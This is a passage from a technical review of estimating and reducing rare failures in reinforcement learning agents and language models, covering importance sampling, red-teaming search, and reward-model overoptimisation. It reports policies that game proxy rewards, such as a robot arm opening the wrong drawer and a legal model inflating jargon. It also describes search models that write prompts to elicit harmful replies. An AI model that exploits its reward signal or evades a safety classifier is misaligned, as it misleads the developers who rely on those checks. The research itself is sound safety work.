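| Environment and objective | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wall with a narrow gap, standard | 0.68 | 16.23 |
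| Wall with a narrow gap, new | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Scattered round obstacles, standard | 0.73 | 9.21 |
| Scattered round obstacles, new | 4.10 | 7.04 |

With the new objective, failures came from genuine attempts at shorter routes, and successful runs had lower costs. These results came from dynamic programming, which solves a simplified grid version of the problem. Reinforcement learning found successful routes with higher costs in three of the four environments and did not use the narrow gap. Schmid and colleagues suggest this may be because it started from a policy trained for maximum safety and relaxed it only afterwards.

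In another environment with a narrow gap, raising the multiplier from 16 to 20 increased the success rate from 47% to 96%, as the policy switched from the gap to the longer route. A small change in the multiplier can therefore cause a large change in safety, as it does near $\lambda = 750$ in the running example.

The new objective no longer rewards the agent for failing at little loss, but the agent can still use the failures it is allowed to improve performance. In the running example, successful swerves also save time, so the constrained agent would still swerve in some hazards. With a limit of one failure in a million, giving up could save very little on average, but every permitted failure could still be deliberate.

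## Rare harmful outputs of language models

A language model is also a policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete reply.

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in a million, and its developers have a perfect yes/no classifier of harm. A training run of 1,000 updates with 500 replies each has a 61% chance of containing no harmful reply. In that case, the classifier returns 0 every time and contributes nothing to the gradient. At a billion requests a day, the model would still give about 1,000 harmful replies daily. If the classifier instead wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 1,000, nearly all of the safety gradient would come from false alarms.

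If a language model produces harmful output once in a million replies on average, one prompt in a million may trigger it every time, or every prompt may have a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it. Searching for dangerous prompts helps in the first case, while the second requires searching the model's possible replies.

Developers of language models have one advantage over developers of driving agents, which is that they can calculate the probability of any particular reply without waiting for the model to produce it. They can do this because the model computes an exact probability for every possible next token. Several of the methods below depend on this.

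### Classifiers trained on provoked examples

A harm classifier must be trained on harmful examples, but ordinary replies contain almost none, so developers provoke them. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to filter out story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers added those examples to its training data. This roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find another miss, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software aid and from 20 to 44 minutes without one. The added examples made no measurable difference to the classifier's performance on ordinary text.

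*Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) fitted a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then used both to train a language model, adjusting a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost below a limit. The cost model gives every reply a graded score, so it supplies a gradient even when no sampled reply is harmful. Training makes replies that resemble harmful ones less likely, which helps if the same change also makes the rare harmful replies less likely.

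A limit on average cost has little effect on rare failures. If harmless replies have a cost of −1, harmful ones have a cost of 1,000, and one reply in a million is harmful, the average cost is about −0.999, well below a limit of 0.

Developers can also run reinforcement learning on prompts chosen to provoke harmful replies, which may then be common enough to give a strong gradient. This is a curriculum without importance weights, and it relies on the training generalizing to failures that the prompts did not provoke. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that robustness generally transfers poorly between methods of searching for failures. They instead suggest estimating the probability of the failure and training the model to lower that estimate.

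### Estimating the probability from inside the model

Wu and Hilton studied a case simple enough to check, the probability that a language model outputs one particular token after a random input. They drew each input token independently, for example from English words or Python code, and the model always chose its highest-scoring next token. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions, with 256 target tokens for each combination. Using 4.3 billion random inputs, they measured the true probabilities, which were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

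Two of their methods use importance sampling. They make inputs more common if those inputs raise the target token's score, then reweight the results. The other two use what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, which needs no input that triggers the event. The more elaborate version, quadratic logit decomposition, works as follows:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the internal activations just before the final layer.
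2. Split each set of activations into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that are uncorrelated across the inputs.
3. Treat the parts as independent, and combine every $a$ with every $b$ to get $n^2$ artificial activations.
4. Report the share of these for which the target token would win.

With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough in principle to detect an event with a probability of one in a billion. The simpler version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then estimates the probability from the tail.

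Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition, which was more accurate than the normal fit. The normal fit was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because some events are easy to estimate but practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives the hash's probability.

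"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" proposes using gradient descent to lower the estimated probability of a rare output when the estimate is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, but does not test this. For importance sampling, the paper notes, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. Extrapolation could offer something new, but each of its two versions has a weakness. Quadratic logit decomposition counts combinations, and a tiny change in the parameters does not change the count, so developers would first have to replace it with a smooth approximation. The normal fit is already smooth, but its estimates are nearly useless. Training against it could also narrow the typical spread of scores without affecting a separate mechanism that activates on one input in ten million.

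A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), finds that both families of methods have problems at the rarest targets. Importance sampling over inputs often finds no trigger and returns zero, which also gives no training signal. Extrapolation tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent and language models' activations contain extreme outliers. Its method instead splits the event into a series of score levels and multiplies the conditional probabilities of passing from one level to the next, similar to starting short runs at each stage of a chain of mishaps.

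### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate across prompts. They define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that produces 100 harmless replies may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. Total risk can be high even when every prompt looks safe. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%.

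The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the score exceeded by one prompt in $n$ rises roughly linearly with $\log n$ when $n$ is large. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extend it to larger $n$.

Suppose 1% of test prompts have an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and 0.1% have one above $10^{-5}$. Between these two points, $-\log p$ falls by a sixth. On a straight-line extrapolation, $-\log p$ falls by a sixth of its current value each time $n$ grows tenfold. The forecast elicitation probability is about 0.0003 for the riskiest prompt in 100,000 and about 0.0013 for the riskiest in a million.

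Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, using prompts that sought dangerous chemical or biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but some misses were very large, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. For safety, the lower share of underestimates may matter more than the average error.

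Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful text, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. A smaller test used repeated sampling and counted any reply that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5. All the tests drew the small and large sets of prompts from the same source. Real attackers adapt their prompts to the model, which Jones and colleagues did not study.

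When the scores come from the probability of a specific text, the forecast is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, but training the model to lower it would be a mistake. The forecast extrapolates a line fitted to the ten highest scores, and raising the lower scores among them flattens the line and lowers the forecast. For a forecast from 1,000 prompts to 100,000, raising any of the six lowest has this effect if the ten scores already lie on a line. Gradient descent would therefore make the four riskiest prompts safer and the next six more dangerous.

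The forecast works better for deciding how to search for harmful outputs. Jones and colleagues used it to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap search model or fewer from an expensive one. It chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often correct. In settings where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as a warning of how close a model is to failing.

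### A denser reward for finding prompts

A search model that writes prompts has the same lack of training signal as the model it is testing. Suppose one prompt elicits a harmful reply with probability $10^{-6}$ and another with probability $10^{-4}$. If the search model's reward is the number of harmful replies in 100 attempts, the reward for each prompt will be zero at least 99% of the time, although the second prompt is 100 times as likely to elicit one.

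Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains reinforcement learning agents to write realistic prompts that bring out specified behaviours in open-weight models, including Llama and Qwen. The lab developed a *propensity bound* for this kind of search. According to its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, this is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies meet a criterion written in ordinary language.

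A standard inequality shows how a lower bound can give a denser reward. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the tested model's probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $q$ be any distribution that produces only harmful replies. Then

$$\log \Pr(\text{harm} \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\big].$$

The developers can evaluate the right side without the tested model producing a harmful reply, because they only need the probability it assigns to replies sampled from $q$. Suppose a prompt has two possible harmful replies, with probabilities $8 \times 10^{-7}$ and $2 \times 10^{-7}$. If $q$ always produces the first, the bound gives $8 \times 10^{-7}$, or 80% of the true total. If $q$ produces them in the ratio 4 to 1, the bound is exact. A search model can therefore receive a higher reward for a better prompt long before any attack succeeds.

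A lower bound on the risk is a good objective for a search model to maximize, because a high bound proves that the risk is high. It is a poor objective for training the tested model to be safe. Suppose the tested model can give two harmful replies and $q$ produces only the first. If training removes that reply and $q$ doesn't change, the bound falls towards zero while the second reply is as likely as before. The prompts found by the search are still useful as training data, but training on them is again adversarial training.

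A successful search also does not show how often users would write the prompts it finds. Jones and colleagues warn that optimisation can find cases too rare to matter and can miss others by searching in the wrong place.

### Separating the event from the search signal

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second kind of rarity, in which the prompt is fixed and the harm depends on which tokens the model samples. The proposal distribution for importance sampling is a copy of the model with slightly changed weights, trained to produce the event often. The importance weight of a sampled reply $y$ is $p(y)/q(y)$, where $p$ is the original model and $q$ is the copy.

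Older methods usually define the rare event as a score, such as queue length, crossing a threshold, and use the same score to steer the search. Many harms have no such score. For example, an agent either deleted important data or did not, and there may be no natural measure of how close it came. The ideal steering signal would be an exact risk critic, but its value before the first token is itself the probability that the developers want to estimate.

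Yang and colleagues therefore separate the two roles. A yes/no indicator alone defines the event, and a differentiable surrogate only steers the training of the proposal. The final estimate uses the indicator and the exact weights, so a flawed surrogate, like a flawed classifier that guides a driving simulator, adds noise but no bias. They name three properties that make a surrogate useful:

- **Observability:** it gives informative values even for replies in which the event does not occur.
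- **Alignment:** increasing it tends to make the event more likely.
- **Recall:** it gives high values to all the important ways in which the event can happen.

A surrogate doesn't have to be precise, meaning that it can take high values when the event does not occur. Suppose the event is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive command. A surrogate could reward the command alone. If only one in 20 such commands follows a gain in permissions, 19 in 20 samples are wasted, but the estimate is still correct on average. A surrogate that recognises only one of two destructive commands is worse, because the proposal may hardly ever produce the other, and the estimate will then usually be too low.

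Training adjusts the proposal to increase the surrogate minus a penalty,

$$S(y) - \lambda \sum_{\ell} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid y_{<\ell})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid y_{<\ell})\big),$$

where $y_{<\ell}$ is the text before token $\ell$ and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the proposal's next-token probabilities are from the original ones. If $\lambda$ is too small, the proposal concentrates on a few easy ways to produce the event. If it is too large, the event remains rare. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during training according to how uneven the observed weights are.

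The formula for the error shows why both parts matter. Let $r$ be the share of the proposal's replies that contain the event, and let $\chi^2$ measure how unevenly the proposal has amplified the different ways of producing it. With $N$ samples, the squared relative error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{(1-r)+\chi^2}{r}.$$

The training procedure targets an unevenness corresponding to $\chi^2 = 9$. At that level, if the event appears in 30% of the proposal's replies, an estimate accurate to 10% needs about 3,200 samples. Plain sampling would need 100 billion for an event with a probability of $10^{-9}$. However, as in the driving tests, the observed weights do not reveal a type of failure that the proposal has missed, so they cannot confirm that the procedure has reached its target.

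### Results on 319 events

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. Of the 319 events, 246 were the appearance of a particular token in a short continuation. Another 63 required a simple profanity classifier's score to cross a threshold, and ten required three words to appear together, in a set order or in any order. The surrogate for a single token was its average log-probability at each step.

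The table shows results for 10-token continuations by GPT-2 Small. Each sample count is the number needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. The last column compares total computing time, including the time to train the proposal, with that of plain sampling.

| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Proposal samples | Gain in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
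| One token (average of ten events) | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 |
| Three words in order, rarest | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| Three words in any order, rarest | $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Three words in order, most common | $2.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |

For single tokens with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method's average speedup over plain sampling on GPT-2 Small was more than 800-fold at every reported accuracy level and length. With 50-token continuations, the method took about 37 minutes, compared with an estimated 25 days for plain sampling. For common events, training the proposal takes far more computing time than it saves.

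The gains for combinations of words are smaller partly because those events are less rare. But three words in any order, though far more common than the single tokens, needed 12 times as many proposal samples. The proposal has to cover every order of the words. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues also used a proposal trained for one word on events that added required or alternative words. The error grew as the event differed more from what the surrogate rewarded.

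Yang and colleagues compared their method with one by Dorman and colleagues (2026), which uses a score to guide a random walk through possible replies. They tested both on five single-token events and gave the random walk 1.38 times the computing budget. The random walk gave good estimates for the two most common events but never produced the other three, which had probabilities below $10^{-5}$. Yang and colleagues' method estimated all five within a factor of two. They also cite a method by Angell and colleagues (2026) that reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful outputs with probabilities around $10^{-4}$, but it needs examples of the behaviour to start from.

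Single tokens made the results checkable because their probabilities have a shortcut. For a target token $v$, each ordinary continuation gives the estimate

$$\sum_{\ell} p(v \mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbb{1}[v \text{ has not yet appeared}].$$

This estimator adds up the probability that the token appears for the first time at each step, so even a continuation without the token contributes to the estimate. For a token with a probability of $4 \times 10^{-9}$, about a million continuations gave a standard error of 0.74%, although the token would almost certainly appear in none of them. About 5,600 continuations would therefore give a standard error of 10%, and no proposal has to be trained. The largest measured gains are thus on events that do not need the method. Yang and colleagues chose these events as stand-ins for harms that have no such shortcut and no precise reference probabilities.

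The surrogates were also unusually good, since a token's log-probability almost directly measures the event. It is harder to write a differentiable signal for deception or a damaging plan. The longest continuations had 50 tokens, whereas an agent may write many thousands, and every extra token adds a factor to the weight. The gains were already smaller on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2 Small. Larger tests would take a lot of compute because the researchers had to repeat each estimate many times to measure its reliability. The single-token experiments alone took about 25 million passes through the models, each on 128 sequences.

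### Training on the estimate

Yang and colleagues use their method only to measure probabilities, but the same samples would give the importance-weighted policy gradient used for driving agents. This gradient can be computed without differentiating the classifier or the surrogate, and it gives the most weight to the harmful replies that the original model is most likely to produce. Adversarial training, by contrast, uses whichever failures the search finds first. After each update, developers can recompute the weights with the model's new probabilities and reuse the samples, until the model has changed so much that the proposal no longer covers its likely failures.

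The main obstacle is that each proposal covers one event and one prompt. GPT-2 Small always continued "Once upon a time", and Gemma-2 always responded to a request for a story. Training one proposal for Gemma-2 took about 45 minutes on a single GPU, so developers could not train one for every prompt users might write. They could use elicitation probabilities to pick the riskiest prompts and train proposals only for those, but this would miss risks spread thinly over millions of ordinary prompts.

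## What happens when the policy is trained against the classifier

Most of the calculations so far treated the classifier as fixed, but in practice the policy and the classifier change together. The policy learns from the classifier's predictions, and the policy's behaviour determines which episodes the classifier can learn from.

### Failures leave the training data

Suppose the designers of the running example retrain the classifier on the latest million episodes. While the agent brakes at half of all hazards, those episodes contain 500 swerves at hazards, 90 of which end in a crash. Once it brakes 99.9% of the time, they contain about one swerve, and there is about an 84% chance that no swerve ends in a crash. These later episodes contain almost no evidence that swerving is dangerous. If the classifier is trained only on them and its prediction drifts towards zero, the agent starts to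 swerve and crash again. Lipton and colleagues saw this kind of cycle in the agents they tested without a fear model.

The remaining failures also differ from the labelled ones. At first, nine in ten crashes follow a swerve, but once the policy brakes 99.9% of the time, about 99% follow braking. The early data contain only ten crashes after braking. If ice causes half of these, the classifier has only five examples of the icy crashes that will later make up about half of the total.

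The obvious remedy is to keep old failures in the training data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) does this for a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk without falling. Its critic estimates the probability that the robot stays up for the next $H$ steps. The critic learns from an unsafe buffer, which holds steps followed by a fall within $H$ steps, and a safe buffer, which holds steps not followed by a fall. Every training batch takes 80% of its examples from the unsafe buffer and 20% from the safe one, however rare falls have become. Later falls count less, and one 25 steps away has 28% of the weight of an immediate one.

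Training the classifier on a fixed mix of safe and unsafe examples keeps the unsafe ones from disappearing, but as with any resampling by label, its scores are no longer true probabilities. If unsafe steps become ten times rarer, a score of 50% corresponds to a probability about ten times lower than before, so a fixed alarm threshold flags steps that are less likely to be unsafe as the policy improves.

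Old labels also describe the old policy, which may have fallen after a stumble that the current policy would survive. If the simulator can restart from stored states, designers can relabel those states by running the current policy from them. In the running example, about 460 restarts after a swerve are enough to estimate the crash risk to within 10%. An agent that swerves in 1 of 1,000 hazards would need about 460 million ordinary episodes to collect the same amount of data.

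### Missed dangers and false alarms

Ju and colleagues make their critic cautious by training an ensemble of five models and averaging the most pessimistic 40% of the predictions (two of the five). A shield then changes the robot's action as little as possible to keep the predicted safety from falling too quickly. An extra loss trains the policy to propose actions that the shield would not change, so the policy relies less on being overridden. When the models disagree, the shield allows a larger violation of its rule. Disagreement can therefore trigger more interventions but make each correction smaller.

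The table compares this critic with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor, when random pushes disturb the robot. A missed danger is an unsafe episode that the model predicts to be safe, which the paper calls a false positive.

| | Ju and colleagues | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers, flat ground | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Missed dangers, uneven ground | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms, flat ground | 7.4% | 1.6% |
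| False alarms, uneven ground | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Warning before a fall, flat ground | 0.60 s | 0.24 s |
| Warning before a fall, uneven ground | 0.50 s | 0.34 s |

The new critic missed fewer dangers but raised more false alarms. The absolute error rates are doubtful because they conflict with the paper's reported accuracies of about 60%. As defined, the error rates for flat ground imply that the new critic's accuracy was above 90%.

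To see when this exchange is worthwhile, suppose the agent in the running example loses 100,000 units in a crash and 120 units more by braking than by swerving. If the classifier misses the danger of swerving, the agent saves 120 units by not braking, but its expected loss from crashes rises by 16,000, for a net loss of 15,880. If the classifier raises a false alarm when swerving is as safe as braking, the agent brakes and loses 120 units. One missed danger is therefore as bad as about 132 false alarms, and the agent should brake whenever the probability that swerving is dangerous exceeds 0.75%.

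Chirra and colleagues found that false alarms last longer than missed dangers because the policy stays away from the places where new feedback would correct them. When events are rare, missed dangers are also slow to correct, because the correction comes only from crashes, and an agent that swerves at every hazard crashes about once in 5,600 episodes.

In further tests by Ju and colleagues, their full method had the highest success rates across all frequencies of random pushes, ahead of plain PPO and PPO with a different learned shield. Of the horizons they compared (1, 10, 25 and 50 steps), 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise, although the paper's list of settings gives 5. With one step, the shield reacted too late, and with 50 it often became so cautious that the robot performed worse. A critic that sees the state and action did better under pushes, while one that sees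 only the state and uses a simulator model to predict the next state did better under frequent action noise. No test removed the two buffers or the ensemble, so the results don't show how much either contributed. All the experiments were in simulation.

### Training favours underestimated risks

Even an unbiased classifier will, on average, underestimate the risk of actions that the policy chooses for their low predicted risk. Suppose ten actions all have a true crash risk of 0.02, and the classifier's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest of ten such errors averages −1.54 standard deviations, so the lowest predicted risk averages about 0.005, roughly a quarter of the true risk. If the agent picks that action, its risk would typically appear to be well below a limit of 0.01, although the true risk is twice the limit.

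In this case the agent loses nothing by its choice, because all ten actions are equally dangerous. The agent makes worse choices when the errors are larger for unfamiliar actions. Suppose nine familiar actions have a risk of 0.02 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.005, while one unfamiliar action has a risk of 0.05 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The unfamiliar action looks safest about 23% of the time, although it is the most dangerous of the ten.

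An ensemble can offset this effect only for errors its members do not share. The table shows how far the predicted risk of the chosen action falls below its true risk when there are ten equally risky actions. The unit is the standard deviation of one model's error.

| Prediction used | Errors independent across models | Half the error variance shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
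| Average of five models | 0.69 | 1.19 | 1.54 |
| Average of the two most pessimistic of five | about 0 | 0.65 | 1.54 |

If the five models' errors were independent, the rule that Ju and colleagues use would almost exactly cancel the selection effect. But models trained on the same few failures probably share many errors. If those failures include no crash on ice, all five models may rate ice as safe.

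Algorithms with safety constraints show the same bias. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared the cost predictions of SAC-Lag, a version of SAC with a Lagrange multiplier, with the average cost over 100 real episodes. SAC-Lag severely underestimated the cost and often broke its safety limit. Whenever the multiplier is above zero, the policy is trained to lower the predicted cost, so it favours actions whose cost is underestimated. Temporal difference learning can then spread those errors to other states. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also names underestimated costs as a key cause of violations during training.

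*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains why this error matters more for cost than for reward. A reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, but a constraint compares the predicted cost with a fixed limit, so the size of the prediction matters too. That paper and the 2024 one replace the cost estimate with an upper confidence bound. The 2026 paper raises estimates in high-cost regions and uses a factor to limit overcorrection.

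Rare events make the bias harder to detect. A hundred episodes are enough to check a penalty that accumulates in most episodes, but if one episode in 10,000 has a crash, a hundred episodes will contain no crash 99% of the time.

### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied policies optimised against reward models, which predict which of two language-model replies a person would prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label the training data for smaller proxy models. As the policy was optimised against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

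Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the original policy as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. When they generated several replies and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the brackets. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem, but penalising KL had about the same effect as stopping early.

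Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent normal noise, selecting for a higher proxy score still raises the true reward, though by less than the proxy score rises. Independent noise therefore cannot explain the fall in true reward, which requires errors that grow in the regions that training moves the policy towards. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that an imperfect proxy does not always lead to a decline.

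A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a rare output can cause one. A model gives three answers with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because the rare answer has a feature that the proxy wrongly rewards. If training maximises the score $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original policy $\pi_0$ (this $\beta$ is a penalty weight, unlike the one above), the best policy is

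$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Applying this formula to the example gives the following results.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of the rare answer | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Mild training mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first, so quality improves. Stronger training moves probability to the rare answer, which the designers would rarely have seen in the original data.

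Collecting more pairwise comparisons increases the achievable gain, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models the problem as using these comparisons to choose among independent normal variables. The achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. In the simplest case, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. The formula fit the paper's experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model well. However, it describes typical quality, and rare catastrophic failures are unlikely to follow a normal distribution.

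Performance can also start to decline early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal questions with a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

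### A failure that grows alongside success

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CriticHack* that task success and a particular kind of failure can rise together, so designers can't rely on a falling success rate to reveal the problem. They trained a robot arm policy to open the middle of several drawers, using Robometer, a model that scores camera images for task success. The simulator recorded which drawer opened. The table shows the results over 512 test conditions, including results for RoboReward-8B, another model of this kind.

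| Training signal | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong one instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% |

The pattern also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% after training on true completion.

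Before the policy was trained against it, Robometer had an AUC of 0.85 for separating successes from all failures, but only 0.54, barely better than chance, for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures. The overall AUC was high because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

The result follows from the formula for $\pi_\beta$. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. Successes scored 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all runs was 0.32, so both became more common and replaced runs in which the robot achieved little. By the same rule, if the policy is penalised for predicted risk, a type of failure becomes more common when its predicted risk is below the average for the behaviour it can replace.

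This gives designers a test to use before training. They run the original policy, label its failures by type and compare each type's average score. In nine studies, the test correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase, and Luo and colleagues made seven of these predictions before training. In one block-stacking task, the share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement the test had flagged and fell to zero in the two it had not. The test needed 120 to 512 runs of the policy, compared with 5,040 to train it once.

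To correct the score, Luo and colleagues moved the objects that the instruction did not mention back to their original positions in the simulator, rendered the images again and scored those, so that opening the wrong drawer earned no credit. The policy trained on the new score opened the right drawer in 31.3% of runs and the wrong one in 16.0%, about the same as a policy trained on true completion.

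The failures in these experiments were common. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of appearing in 512 episodes, so designers would first have to search for examples.

### Retraining on the current policy

If the classifier's errors appear where the old data are thin, designers can collect new labels there. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this with a small language model. In each of four rounds, they labelled new replies from the current policy, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again. The labels again came from a larger reward model instead of human judges.

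The gap between the proxy and the true score narrowed with each round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Training the reward model on data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest data or a sample of fixed size. This supports keeping old failures in the training data, although these experiments did not involve rare events.

Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not clearly improve on the latest one. With larger reward models, averaging their scores and taking the lowest of their scores both came close to the results from pooling all the data. Restarting each round of policy training from the original policy was most reliable. Policies that had already overoptimised often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

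Newly labelled ordinary behaviour would include almost no rare failures, so each round of retraining also needs a new search for the current policy's failures, for example in simulated hazards.

The classifier's risk score is a poor guide for part of the search for its errors. The most damaging errors are failures in situations the classifier rates as safe, and a search that follows the score will rarely visit those situations. Designers can reserve some episodes for situations with low predicted risk, or for situations where the models in an ensemble disagree, but they still have to record the true outcome.

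### Verifying the policy on true events

Training a policy on a classifier's output can weaken the classifier as an independent check, because the policy may learn to change the output without preventing the event. The final test should therefore measure the event itself, such as contact between the car and a pedestrian in the simulator, in new episodes not used to train the policy or the classifier.

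The drawer experiments show that the classifier's own score can be misleading. Training on the original Robometer score raised that score by 0.137 on average, and training on the repaired version raised it by 0.127. Despite these similar gains, wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 percentage points with the original score and 1.9 with the repaired version.

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

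$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million episodes without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, so the designers need 4.7 million episodes, provided they fixed that number in advance. Even a policy with a true rate of one in 10 million has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million episodes.

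The bound applies to one policy chosen before the test. Suppose the designers test 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of exactly one in a million, and release one that passes. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. The same selection effect makes the lowest of ten risk estimates too low. Reducing the 64% chance to 5% takes about 6 million failure-free episodes per version. Accelerated testing can reduce the number of episodes needed, but the $3/n$ rule does not hold for episodes with unequal weights.

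*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* sets out what such evidence can establish. A test in simulation bounds the real failure rate only after adding three sources of error:

- the sampling error, which the $3/n$ rule covers
- the difference between the simulated system and the real one
- the difference between the simulated environment and the real one.

Running more episodes reduces only the sampling error. If the simulator leaves out a type of failure, such as the crashes with oncoming cars in the earlier example, no number of simulated episodes will reveal it.

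The paper cites target rates of $10^{-4}$ per item for robots that handle objects and $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for aircraft. By the $3/n$ rule, verifying these rates would take 30,000 clean items and 3 billion clean flight hours. To reduce the sampling needed, the paper proposes proving mathematically that the system is safe in some situations and sampling only the rest. If a proof covered 99% of episodes, an overall rate below 1 in 1,000,000 would require a rate below 1 in 10,000 in the remaining 1%. Verifying that would take 30,000 clean episodes from that 1%. But the paper acknowledges that current proof methods don't yet work well for complex AI models and environments.

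Every policy update also requires a new verification, because a single update can change behaviour substantially. A team that retrains its policy ten times and wants the same one-in-a-million bound for each version needs 30 million clean episodes in total. The paper suggests accelerated testing to keep up with the updates, but does not identify an effective solution that anyone has put into practice.
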